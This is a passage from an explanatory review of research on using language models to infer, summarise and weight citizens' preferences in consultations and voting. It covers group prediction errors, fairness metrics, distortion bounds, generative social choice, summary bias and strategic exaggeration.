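| Education | Llama | 6.3 → 7.2 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
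| Race | Claude | 12.4 → 18.5 | 4.3 → 6.1 |
| Race | Llama | 13.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 6.9 |

Chance could explain both of Llama's changes when education was removed, the fall in its average error when gender was removed, and both models' changes in the largest error when race was removed. The other changes are clearer. Removing gender helped both models, removing education helped Claude a great deal, and removing race made the average error about 40% larger for both. Individual accuracy hardly changed, so measuring it alone would not have revealed these effects.

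Removing race had a different effect because the rest of the profile couldn't replace it. Without race, Claude's predicted Democratic share among Black voters went from within a point of the true share to 18.5 points too low. Deleting every sensitive attribute is therefore a bad general rule. A council would have to test the removal of each label on its own questions and check the errors for all its groups. The comparisons here cover only the groups defined by the removed label, so they don't show whether dropping gender made the errors by race or age worse.

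### Repeated queries and fairness instructions

Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer reduces errors only if the model's mistakes vary from run to run. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not significantly change the largest error for a racial group, for either model in any election.

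Majority voting, which counts each person's most likely answer as their vote, can add its own error. Suppose 60% of a group votes Democratic, and a model gives each member a 60% chance of doing so. Averaging those chances gives the correct share, but majority voting gives 100%. In practice, the choice between the two methods never changed a group's share by more than 1.5 points, because the models' predictions were seldom uncertain.

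Qi and colleagues also tried adding an instruction not to understate support for the candidate preferred by people of the voter's race or ethnicity. With this instruction, Claude's error for Native Americans in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, and its largest error for any racial group in 2012 rose from 5.1 to 14.0. Claude probably relied more on the stereotype because the instruction implies that a community shares a preference. The shortfall for men remained between 8 and 11 points.

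A longer prompt, with instructions for the models to consider the individual and the community separately, reduced some of Llama's errors in 2012 and 2016. But it did so by shifting the predictions for every group towards the Democrats, which helped because Llama had predicted too few Democratic votes overall in those years. Altering Llama's internal activations also shifted its predictions for the whole 2020 electorate towards the Democrats, and the error in the overall total grew from 1.4 to 6.6 points.

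### Why collective choices can survive bad predictions

Majumdar and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from the vote on local projects in Aarau. Their models matched residents' individual choices in the real vote only 6% of the time, but under two proportional rules, agreement between the projects that won with AI ballots and the real winners averaged about 70%. One of these rules, the method of equal shares, divides the budget equally among the voters and spends each voter's share only on projects that person supported. Agreement was lower under the usual greedy rule, which funds the most popular projects in order until the money runs out.

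Much of this resilience comes from the voting rule, not from the models. Under equal shares, cheap projects need little support to win, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. When the researchers removed 80% of the voters at random, about 83% of the winning projects still won. A result this stable will also survive many wrong ballots, so it is little evidence that the AI ballots were accurate. Equal shares also funds more projects than the greedy rule, and its advantage shrank from 31.6% to 22.8% when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

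Both studies can be right, because mistakes mostly cancel in a total unless they tend to favour the same side. If 150 of 1,000 predicted votes are wrong and each mistake is equally likely to go either way, the typical net error is about √150, or 12 votes, which is 1.2 points. With 10,000 voters and 1,500 mistakes, it falls to 0.4 points. But if four-fifths of the mistakes favour the same side, the net error is 9 points however many votes are predicted. Intensity scores that are wrong in the same direction across a group would likewise distort a weighted total.

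The two papers share two authors, who present the results as complementary. However, the Aarau comparison measures how many winning projects still win with AI ballots, without checking whose projects lose. If 14 of the 16 winners still won, the agreement would look good even if night workers had been the main supporters of the other two.

### Enlarging a small sample

Predicted preferences can improve an estimate when there are only a few real answers to work from. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies software agents that would express citizens' preferences on individual policies, so that people needn't choose between party programmes. The relevant chapter first appeared as a paper in 2024 and uses models of that period, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2 7B.

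The data came from 8,719 comparisons that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. After training on half the participants, the best model correctly predicted 77% of the other half's choices from their demographics and political orientation, while random guessing would get 50%. The models usually did better than assuming that people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's.

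Gudiño-Rosero then took small random samples of the participants and had the models predict the choices of a fifth of the rest. He compared each policy's resulting win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won, with its win rate among all 267 people. With a 5% sample, the real answers alone explained about 30% of the variation in win rates, and adding predictions raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that adding predictions helps when the sample is below about 30%.

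The gain at 5% was large partly because the starting point was so poor. A sample that size has about 13 people, and each policy appears in only about 13 of their comparisons, so one extra win moves a policy's win rate by nearly 8 points. A simpler statistical way to smooth those rates might have helped too. The target was also the preferences of the 267 volunteers, not those of Brazilians in general.

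All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives or centrists, and graduates' choices more accurately than non-graduates'. This held even when the training data contained equal numbers from each group. Lower accuracy doesn't show the direction of the errors, so the total of conservatives' predicted votes could still have been about right. But an estimate can improve for the whole population while getting worse for one group, and the overall win rates would not show this.

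### Keeping the pattern of opinion intact

Deliberation platforms use preference inference to fill far larger gaps. The benchmark by Lequeu and colleagues tests prediction methods on 14 consultations, including four new ones with almost 90,000 participants and over a million votes. It adds three measures to accuracy:

| Measure | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval Rate Hit Ratio | How many statements keep an approval rate that the real votes make plausible | No method above 95% in any consultation |
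| Consensus Distortion | The largest error in any group's approval of a statement, averaged over statements | 21.7 points for the best method |
| Community Stability | Whether clusters of people who vote alike survive, from about 0 (chance) to 100 (unchanged) | 22.9 for the best method |

Consensus Distortion is close to the group error for the worst-served group on each statement. Checking that a model is equally accurate across groups can't replace this measure. In an example from Lequeu and colleagues, two groups hold opposite views on two statements. A model that predicts 50% support for both statements in both groups is equally inaccurate for each group, so it passes a standard fairness check, even though its predictions show no disagreement between the groups.

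Accuracy explained only 5% of the variation in the hit ratio, 14% in stability and 13% in distortion between political groups. The most accurate method, a neural network called SBGCL, came fifth on the first two measures and sixth on the third. Methods that copy a person's vote on the most similar statement kept approval rates closer to the real ones, but were less accurate and nearly eliminated the clusters. STUMP, which combines the text of the statements with patterns in past votes, was the best compromise. More votes from each participant improved accuracy and reduced distortion, but barely changed the hit ratio or stability.

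The 21.7-point error probably includes a good deal of noise. In two of the three consultations behind that figure, each statement received about six votes on average, and the test held back only 15% of all votes to check the predictions. The figure is also the largest error in any group, so it tends to come from the noisiest one. The hit ratio is reliable only if people who voted on a statement resemble those who didn't. If they differ, a good prediction could move the approval rate outside the plausible range and count as a failure. Even so, a platform that reports only accuracy has not shown that its map of opinion is right.

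### Predicting absent people's votes or leaving them out

Only 1,703 of Aarau's 14,310 eligible residents voted, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025). With turnout that low, predicted votes should be judged by whether they are better than ignoring the residents who didn't vote, not by whether they are perfect.

Predicted votes have the best chance of representing people who vote on some occasions and miss others. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that make a long series of decisions, with software delegates that learn from each member's earlier votes and vote when that member is absent. Without delegates, absences made influence less equal and lengthened the runs of decisions in which a member never got their way. With delegates, these measures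 were typically not significantly different from those under full attendance. However, this kind of delegate can't learn the preferences of someone who never votes, because it has no earlier votes to use.

Majumdar and colleagues started with 252 Aarau voters and removed those who seemed likely to abstain because they had low digital skills, little political engagement or little trust in institutions. Replacing the missing ballots with AI ones brought the outcome closer to that of the full vote. The AI ballots restored up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the full vote for less engaged voters than for voters removed at random. They made a negligible difference for the most active voters.

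These "abstainers" had actually voted and filled in two surveys, so the models had information about what kinds of project each person considered important. Leaving out that information reduced agreement by 18.1%, more than leaving out anything else. A council has no survey answers from residents who ignore its letters.

Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, made a similar comparison using human delegates instead of AI models. They took 222 Aarau voters, treated the less expert half as absent, and simulated them handing their votes to more expert residents of similar age, district and politics. The score is the proportion of project pairs on which the outcome agreed with the full vote, under equal shares.

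| Treatment of the absent half | Agreement with the full vote |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.847 |
| Delegates vote according to their own preferences | 0.825 |
| Delegates cast the average ballot of the people they represent | 0.908 |

Leaving out the absent half changed four of the 16 funded projects. A free clothes exchange and a boule project lost their funding because 64% of their points had come from the people now missing. Delegates who voted their own preferences almost never restored either project, since they were older and gave both few points. Their votes added weight to the preferences of people who had already voted. Averaged ballots restored both projects every time, but the simulation built them from the absent residents' real ballots, which no delegate would have. The 0.908 therefore shows how much good information about absent people would help, rather than what a delegate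 could achieve.

A model's prediction could resemble either kind of delegate. If it mostly reproduces the views of active residents, it may be worse than no prediction. Across 20 other participatory budgets, delegates who voted their own preferences typically made no difference.

Leaving people out isn't neutral, since it amounts to assuming that they would have voted like everyone else. For a simple yes-or-no total, predictions therefore help only if:

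size of the group error for absent people < gap between absent people and participants

Suppose 40% of residents are absent, and 60% of those absent support the night bus, compared with 45% of those who took part. True support is 51%, but counting only participants gives 45%. Adding predictions that put absent residents' support 10 points too low gives 47%, which is closer to the truth. If the predictions are 20 points too low, the result is 43%, which is worse than leaving absent residents out. With errors as large as those in the presidential elections, predictions would make the estimate more accurate where absent residents differ sharply from participants, and less accurate where the two groups are much alike.

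The comparison also applies only to people who would have liked to take part, because Majumdar and colleagues exclude those who abstain on purpose. If a council predicts a vote for someone who is boycotting its consultation, it misrepresents them even if it guesses their opinion correctly.

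## How errors in the scores change a collective decision

When a system predicts a vote wrongly, it puts somebody on the wrong side. With intensity scores, it can put everybody on the right side and still reach the wrong result. The simplest way to combine stances and scores is a weighted total:

total = Σ *d*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is 1 if person *i* prefers option A and −1 if they prefer option B, and *s*ᵢ is their intensity score. A wins if the total is above zero, and B wins if it is below.

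### How large a bias it takes

Suppose 60 residents prefer option A, a cheaper timetable, each with a strength of 2. Another 40 prefer option B, which keeps the night bus, each with a strength of 4. A's support adds up to 120 and B's to 160, so B wins by 40.

Now suppose the 40 write tersely, giving the model little evidence, and it scores their preferences at 60% of their true strength. Their 4s become 2.4s, B's support falls to 96, and A wins by 24. The wrong result also matches the head count of 60 to 40, so an official glancing at it would see nothing odd.

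The break-even point is the factor *k* at which the two sides tie:

40 × 4 × *k* = 60 × 2, so *k* = 120 ÷ 160 = 0.75

B still wins if the system underestimates its total by less than 25%. If the true totals had been 160 and 150, an underestimate of just over 6% would have reversed the result.

A council doesn't know the true totals, but it can run the same calculation on the scores it has. With A ahead by 120 to 96, the result would change if the night-bus supporters' true total were more than 25% above their scored total. The council can compare that 25% with the signed error it found when it checked the group's scores against self-reports.

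### More participants reduce random error but not bias

As with predicted votes, random errors mostly cancel in a large total, but a group bias doesn't. Suppose each person's score is also off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2, as large as the average A supporter's score. If the errors are independent, the error in the total for *n* people has a standard deviation of 2 × √*n*, which grows more slowly than B's true lead, which is proportional to *n*.

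| | 100 residents | 10,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| B's true lead | 40 | 4,000 |
| Typical random error in the lead | 20 | 200 |
| Random error as a share of the lead | 50% | 5% |
| Shift caused by the group bias | 64 | 6,400 |
| Group bias as a share of the lead | 160% | 160% |

With 100 residents, random error alone would make A, the wrong option, win about 2% of the time. With 10,000, this would practically never happen. But when the bias is also present, a larger consultation makes the wrong result more likely. With 100 residents, random error offsets the bias often enough for B to win about 12% of the time. With 10,000, A's false lead of 2,400 is 12 times the typical random error, so A practically always wins.

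Errors cancel out only if they average zero, as Alipour and Goyal (2026) note in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*. The errors also have to be independent, which is doubtful when one model with one prompt reads every comment. If the model misreads a local phrase, it makes the same error for everyone who uses that phrase.

Random errors can become a bias at the end of the scale. A score of 2 with an error of −3 would become −1, but most systems would record it as 0. If the errors follow a bell curve, recording negative scores as 0 raises the average score of the 60 from 2 to about 2.17 and barely affects the 40. B's expected lead then shrinks from 40 to about 31, and adding participants won't correct this bias.

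### Raw totals, caps, budgets and head counts

The council could choose a rule that is less affected by such errors. To compare equal budgets with the other rules, the example needs a second decision, say about a park. The 60 people care about the park at strength 6 and the 40 at strength 4. Under equal budgets, the system rescales each person's scores to add up to 10 points across both decisions. The table shows the support for A and B on the bus decision.

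| Rule | True scores | The 40 scored at 60% throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Raw totals | 120–160, B wins | 120–96, A wins |
| Scores capped at 3.5 | 120–140, B wins | 120–96, A wins |
| Equal budgets of 10 points | 150–200, B wins | 150–200, B wins |
| Stances only | 60–40, A wins | 60–40, A wins |

Adding up the raw scores preserves all the information about how strongly people care, including who has the most at stake overall. It also carries every bias in the scores into the result and rewards exaggeration.

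A cap limits how much one extreme score can affect the decision, whether the person exaggerated or the model made an error. It doesn't help people whose scores are too low, and it reduces the influence of people who really do care intensely. In this example, A wins under any cap below 3, even if every score is accurate.

Equal budgets cancel the bias completely here, because the model underestimates the 40 by the same proportion on both decisions and the rescaling undoes it. If the 40 had written more fully about the park and the model underestimated them only on the bus, the two options would tie at 150 points each. Equal budgets also erase real differences in how much people care overall. Suppose the 60 cared about the bus at strength 2 and about the park at only 0.5. Rescaling would give each of them 8 points on the bus, and A would win by 480 to 200 because its supporters cared so little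 about the park.

Counting only stances keeps votes equal and prevents errors in the strength scores from affecting the result. Errors in the stances can still change it, as the presidential predictions showed. But the council then has no way to notice that 40 people would lose much more than 60 would gain.

*A knapsack for collective decision-making* (2024) offers some evidence from simulations in which groups of stakeholders misjudge the value of projects. It explains that plain averages let one group with a large error skew the outcome, while methods with a fixed range limit that group's influence. When all projects cost the same, quadrupling the errors reduced the accuracy of the Borda count least. In another set-up, the Borda count was the worst method when errors were small but did better than several others when errors were large. The case for a rule that uses less of the information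 in the scores therefore gets stronger as the scores get less accurate.

### The price of using only rankings

Economists and computer scientists use "distortion" to measure how much welfare a council could lose by ignoring how strongly people care. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible ratio between the total welfare of the best option and that of the option the rule picks, across all sets of preferences consistent with the ballots. In the bus example, counting stances picks an option worth 120 when another is worth 160, which gives a ratio of 1.33 for that one set of preferences.

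Without further assumptions, distortion has no limit. The 40 could care a thousand times as much and the count would still be 60 to 40. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) concludes more generally that every deterministic rule, one that involves no lottery, then has unbounded distortion. Researchers therefore restrict how strongly people can care, often by assuming that each person's values for all the options add up to 1, which gives everyone an equal budget. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) notes that without some such restriction, rankings reveal little about total welfare.

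*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the results. Its first example has two options and an evenly split electorate. Half the voters slightly prefer A, valuing both options at about 1/2. The other half value B at 1 and A at 0. The vote is tied, so a voting rule may well pick A, even though its total welfare is about a third of B's.

The guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. Plurality elects the option with the most first choices, so with five options the winner is the favourite of at least a fifth of the voters. Each of those voters values it at 1/5 or more, because it is their favourite and their values add up to 1. The winner's welfare is therefore at least 1/25 of the largest possible total. With *m* options, the best option's welfare is at most *m*² times the winner's. No deterministic rule can improve on that rate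 of growth, and the Borda count has no finite bound. Rules that choose by lottery can reduce the bound to roughly √*m*.

The guarantees are much better if preferences have a spatial structure. Metric distortion treats people and options as points on a map of opinion and judges a winner by its total distance from everyone. The best deterministic rules guarantee a total distance of at most three times the minimum. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) reports that the best known lottery lowers this factor to 2.1248, and that no lottery can guarantee less than 2.1126. The paper also proves that a lottery between two well-chosen candidates beats 3, though only by a tiny amount in the general case.

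These bounds describe worst cases, and *Beyond the worst case* (2023) cautions that they may not explain why certain voting rules succeed in practice. A council also has little reason to think its residents' preferences match the worst case. Alipour and Goyal instead model voters who waver between options according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each option's score in the formula is its value to the voter, from 0 to 1, multiplied by a number β, so a higher β means less wavering. At a β of 5, someone who values A 0.1 more than B ranks A higher 62% of the time, while someone with a gap of 1 does so more than 99% of the time. Across a large electorate, weak preferences partly cancel out but strong ones don't, so the vote shares carry information about strength. At this β, the Borda count's distortion is at most 5.07, however many options there are. Lagerspetz's Borda example looked so bad because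 its voters never wavered, however little was at stake.

One compromise is to collect rankings from people and add a model's estimates of how strongly they care. Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025), in *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, prove limits on the benefits and risks of doing this. A designer can choose how heavily a rule relies on the estimates, between two extremes. With ten options, and ignoring constant factors, a rule that ignores the estimates has a distortion of about 100 whether they are right or wrong. A rule that relies on them as heavily as is safe has a distortion of about 10 if they are right and 1,000 if they are wrong. No deterministic rule can achieve a distortion of about 10 when the estimates are right without risking about 1,000 when they are wrong.

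Tossing a coin between the option the model's estimates favour and the option the best ranking rule picks would avoid most of this trade-off, since it secures, on average, at least half the welfare of the better-informed choice. But few councils would want to justify a coin toss to the residents who lost out. A less awkward way to get extra information is to ask people to put numbers on a few of the options, which *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) studies. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues point out that people can misjudge their own values too, so their framework applies to those answers as well as to a model's estimates.

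### Rules that use a model's estimates openly

Generative social choice applies voting theory to statements that a language model writes. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use it to condense many written opinions into a short slate. With 100 participants and five statements, the procedure works roughly like this:

1. The model writes a statement that some group of 20 people should rate as highly as possible.
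2. The model estimates how each participant would rate it. The 20 with the highest estimates become the people it represents, and they leave the pool.
3. The procedure repeats with the remaining 80 people, then 60, until everyone has a statement.

If the model's answers are perfect, the slate satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. If 20 or more people would all give a rating of at least 5 to a statement that isn't on the slate, at least one of them must already have a statement on the slate that they rate 5 or higher. The same holds for every other rating, so the slate can't entirely leave out a group of 20 or more people who share a view.

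*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) explains that under ordinary justified representation, two very popular statements might be enough to satisfy the condition for a slate of seven, leaving the other five places unconstrained. The balanced version instead makes every statement stand for about the same number of people.

In a pilot on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues built five statements from the opinions of 100 US residents and showed them to 100 others. After the researchers matched each new participant to a statement, 84 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Most work in this area lacks such direct evidence from people. But the ratings measure how fully a statement captures somebody's view, not how much the issue matters to them. The method also gives everyone an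 equal share of the five statements, so 20 people are entitled to one statement however strongly they care.

The guarantee assumes perfect answers. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) shows how it weakens when the answers contain errors. Let β now be the largest error in any estimated rating, and δ the largest shortfall in how much people like the statements the model writes. The guarantee loosens by 2β + δ, and no procedure can do better. On a six-point scale, errors of one point of each kind loosen it by three points. If β is 2 and δ is 1, it loosens by five points, the full distance from 1 to 6, so it no longer guarantees anything.

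Because β is a maximum, a low average error isn't enough. The bound has to hold for every participant and every statement, including the nurse who wrote one line. The worst case is again pessimistic, because in simulations with random errors the slates were much more proportional than the bound required. But a bias against one group is closer to the worst case. The procedure looks first for statements that their supporters rate highly, so if the model underestimates a group's ratings, the statements that group supports may not be chosen until other people's choices have filled much of the slate.

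Boehmer and colleagues also built a working version with GPT-4o that needs only free text. They tested it on drug reviews and on suggestions from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and in most comparisons its average rating was 10% to 40% higher than those of four simpler methods. These ratings came from a second, more elaborate GPT-4o prompt, not from the reviewers or residents. The second prompt's estimates correlated only weakly with those used to build the slates, so at least one of the two prompts must often have been wrong about what people would think. Boehmer and colleagues warn about bias, opacity and manipulation, and say that the method should at most inform decisions.

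In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) object that asking a model to write a fair statement gives it control of the agenda, since nobody can see which trade-offs it made. They instead build the statement one token at a time. A persona model for each participant estimates the probability that the person would write each possible next token, and an explicit rule combines these probabilities.

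One of their rules picks the lottery over statements that maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected utilities. Multiplying one person's utilities by 0.6 multiplies the product by 0.6 for every possible lottery, so the best lottery stays the same. A uniform underestimate therefore does no harm, but, as with equal budgets, the rule also ignores real differences in how strongly people feel overall. If the 60 and the 40 in the bus example got nothing from the option they opposed, this rule would choose A with a probability of 60%, however strongly either side felt. The guarantees also don't cover whether a persona model's token probabilities reflect what a real person wants.

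### Summaries have weights that nobody chose

Most councils will ask a model to summarise residents' comments rather than run a formal rule on them. The summary will make some concerns prominent and drop others, which amounts to weighting them without a formula that anyone can inspect. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) criticises existing methods for handling conflicting opinions implicitly, without a mechanism that determines how much minority views should count. Averaging many people's preference models into one can cause a similar problem. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) cites evidence that this can underweight minorities, and keeps the individual models separate so that a voting rule can combine their outputs.

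Boehmer and colleagues give an example of how a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A summary with two statements of equal length, one for each opinion, covers everybody, but a reader would think the group was evenly split.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, the largest test of summaries. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five models summarise samples of them. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion and judged how well a summary represented it, how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether it would suit policymakers.

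General-purpose models were poor substitutes for these judges, with correlations to people's judgements of at most 0.4 on each of the four qualities. The researchers therefore trained a small specialised model on the human judgements. Its correlation averaged about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model in that test. The researchers then used it to score summaries by 18 models, and the overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 out of 1.

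To test how well the summaries represented minority views, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their view differed from most Americans'. On tariffs, summaries represented the self-described minority up to 0.08 points less well than everyone else. On how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. Opinions that software identified as unusual had gaps of 0.03 and 0.04, while randomly chosen groups of the same size had almost none. The two minority groups overlapped by less than 10%, so the result doesn't depend on a single way of defining a minority.

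How unfair the gaps are is harder to judge. A summary that gave each opinion space in proportion to its support would also cover rare opinions less fully, and the study didn't compare the summaries with that benchmark. The gaps are also based on the specialised judge's scores, which agree moderately with people's. And minority views are not always strongly held. One commenter who described their own view as a minority one was simply unsure about tariffs and wanted more data.

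Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested whether a reader can tell from a debate's summary what each speaker said. They had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speech's main points from the summary alone, and the researchers measured how close it came.

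They needed this method because standard measures barely depend on who said what. In their toy debate about spending on doughnuts, a summary that swapped a supporter's and an opponent's positions scored 0.72 on one common measure, higher than the 0.62 for an accurate paraphrase.

The summaries favoured some speakers in three ways:

- Speakers in the middle of a debate generally fared worse than those at the start or end. The two smallest models left many of them out entirely, while GPT-5 showed the weakest effect.
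- Speakers of languages other than English lost out in the Claude models' summaries. Across the models, the penalty for less common languages appeared even when the models worked from official English translations, so the translations or the measure itself may explain part of it.
- Left-of-centre parties got fuller coverage from the Claude models and, under some methods, from Microsoft's Phi-4. The other parties' points were more often missing than distorted.

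Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the bias by speaking order, but changing the procedure greatly reduced it. In the new procedure, the models first condensed each speech into the same template of issue, position, argument and proposal, then summarised each category across speakers, and then wrote the final text. This probably worked because every speech entered the later stages in a similar form and length. The differences by language and party remained. Phi-4's party bias became measurable only once fewer speeches were left out under the new procedure.

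DeliberationBank found no meaningful effect of order. This is compatible with the parliamentary result, because DeliberationBank's opinions were short survey answers and its judges looked for ideas rather than named speakers. A consultation with long submissions from identifiable groups is closer to the parliamentary case.

Models may also favour certain kinds of argument. When models wrote their own feedback in the rulemaking study by Spangher and colleagues, they seldom argued from experience, and 60% of their points were procedural, compared with 16% of the points in people's comments. If models have the same tendency when they summarise other people's comments, they would probably leave out personal experiences such as "I can't get to work".

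Auditors have at least one formal tool. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) treats each of 75 statements from Bowling Green as a voter who approves of similar statements, then calculates budgets for these voters that help explain which ten statements were included in a summary. Low budgets pointed to people who wanted better traffic flow, a concern that appeared in the input but hardly in the summary. The similarities came from a general embedding model, which may mistake opposite views for similar ones.

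A cruder experiment would test directly whether intensity affects the summaries. The council could rewrite the night-bus supporters' comments to be milder or more forceful, keep their stance and reasons the same, and summarise the whole collection several times for each version. If the night bus is equally prominent in every summary, strength of feeling has no effect on its prominence, whatever instructions the council put in the prompt.

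## Exaggeration by real participants

If a summary gives the night bus more space when its supporters write more forcefully, residents who know this have a reason to sound more desperate than they are. Some users of the AI companion tested by Quan and colleagues learned to adjust their wording so that the system would identify their feelings correctly. Residents could use the same skill to exaggerate their feelings and win a decision.

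A few people who exaggerate can change a close result. On honest scores, the 40 residents who want the night bus at strength 4 outweigh the 60 who want a cheaper timetable at strength 2, by 160 to 120. If six of the 60 exaggerate enough to be scored 10, their side's total rises to 168 and the bus loses. Exaggeration also favours the side that cares less, because its members have more room on the scale. Each of the 60 can add eight points, compared with six for each of the 40. If everybody is scored 10, the totals are 600 to 400, and the result depends only on how many people are on each side.

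### What a voting rule can protect

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the other participants report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this standard to the people whose feedback trains a language model. Under its definition, nobody can expect to get a model they like better by basing their feedback on invented preferences instead of their real ones. The paper also defines a looser version that allows a small gain from misreporting.

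Using the median (the middle answer) as the result meets the standard, but using the mean doesn't. For example, five residents each say how much of a transport budget should go to night buses, on a scale from 0 to 10, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to the figure they actually prefer. Their honest answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the mean and the median are both 5. If the resident who prefers 7 says 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.6, which is closer to what they want, but the median stays at 5. No answer from that resident can raise the median, and an answer below 5 would lower it.

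If the first resident retaliates by answering 0, the mean returns to 5. Neither resident gains when both exaggerate, but one who answers honestly while the other exaggerates will lose.

In a large consultation, one person has little incentive to exaggerate. Among 500 people, those three extra points would raise the mean by only 0.006, which might well be acceptable under the looser standard. But if a campaign persuades a tenth of the participants to add three points each, the mean rises by 0.3, however many people take part.

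The median protects against exaggeration only if people want the score to land at a particular level. Suppose the same five numbers show how much five supporters care about the bus, and all of them want the collective score to be as high as possible. If the supporter at 3 claims 10, the answers become 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10, and the median rises from 5 to 6. Intensity scores used as weights have this problem, because few people who want to win would ask for less weight.

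Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if three or more results can occur and people may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rules without a lottery let one person decide everything. Simple majority voting between two options is strategy-proof, but it counts only which option each person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it.

No rule for choosing between two options can count how strongly people care and stay strategy-proof unless people must give something up to make strong claims. Suppose a rule would keep the bus if the night-shift nurse claimed a 9 and cut it if she claimed a 3, with everyone else's answers unchanged. She would then claim a 9 whenever she wanted the bus, however little she cared. A strategy-proof rule would have to treat her 3 and her 9 alike, and so ignore how much she cares.

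The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method, from economics, charges anyone whose answer changes the result for what the others lose. Suppose two residents value cutting the bus at £2 and £3, and the nurse values keeping it at £9. She wins and pays £5. Claiming £20 would gain her nothing more, and if the bus were worth only £4 to her, exaggerating enough to win would still mean paying £5. The method assumes that £5 means the same to everyone, so it favours the rich. Two allies can also defeat it by both making huge claims, because then neither one's answer changes the result on its own and neither pays.

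### When careful writing stops showing effort

Writing to a council used to take effort too, and that effort was a rough sign that the writer cared. The sign is less reliable now that a chatbot can turn "don't cut my bus" into two heartfelt pages in seconds.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured a similar change on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a tool that drafts a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Unlike employers, the researchers could see who used it.

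They measured effort as the time between a worker first opening a job post and submitting the application, and kept times between 4 seconds and 12 minutes. About 70% of applications had a usable time. The average before ChatGPT was about a minute and a half, so the effort measured was small.

To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate proposals 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal, and these counted double. The other four were general, such as clear English and relevant experience. They rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18, and gave no credit on the five job-specific criteria if more than 96% of a proposal matched another by the same worker. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were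 to each other.

The table converts the paper's results into the change in the tailoring score associated with twice as much time. The second column compares proposals across workers, and the third compares proposals by the same worker.

| Proposals | Across workers | Within the same worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | +0.60 | +0.43 |
| After March 2024, without the site's tool | +0.79 | +0.35 |
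| After March 2024, with the site's tool | −0.67 | −0.24 |

Before ChatGPT, more tailored proposals tended to be the ones workers had spent longer on, but among proposals written with the tool, they tended to be the ones that took less time. Proposals written with the tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. People who spent longer may have been replacing parts of a well-tailored draft with their own words, but the data don't show the reason.

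The old relation still held among proposals written without the site's tool, although workers may have used ChatGPT for some of these. Employers couldn't tell which proposals had been written with the tool, and they gave tailoring less weight. Before ChatGPT, a tailoring score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less. After March 2024, it helped only as much as asking for $15 less. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether the worker who got the job would finish it with a five-star rating. Time spent still predicted this, but employers couldn't see how much time a worker had spent.

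Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with no written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This estimates what would happen if proposals became useless, a more extreme case than the one they observed.

In a consultation, as on Freelancer.com, the reader sees a polished text and can't see how much work went into it. But effort there was a sign of ability, not of caring. Freelancers also compete for pay, so they have a stronger reason to polish their writing than most residents do, which suggests the change could be smaller in a consultation. On the other hand, employers find out whether the job gets done and can learn to distrust good writing. A council rarely finds out how much a resident cared, so it could go on rewarding polished submissions for years.

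### The fivefold rise in complaints

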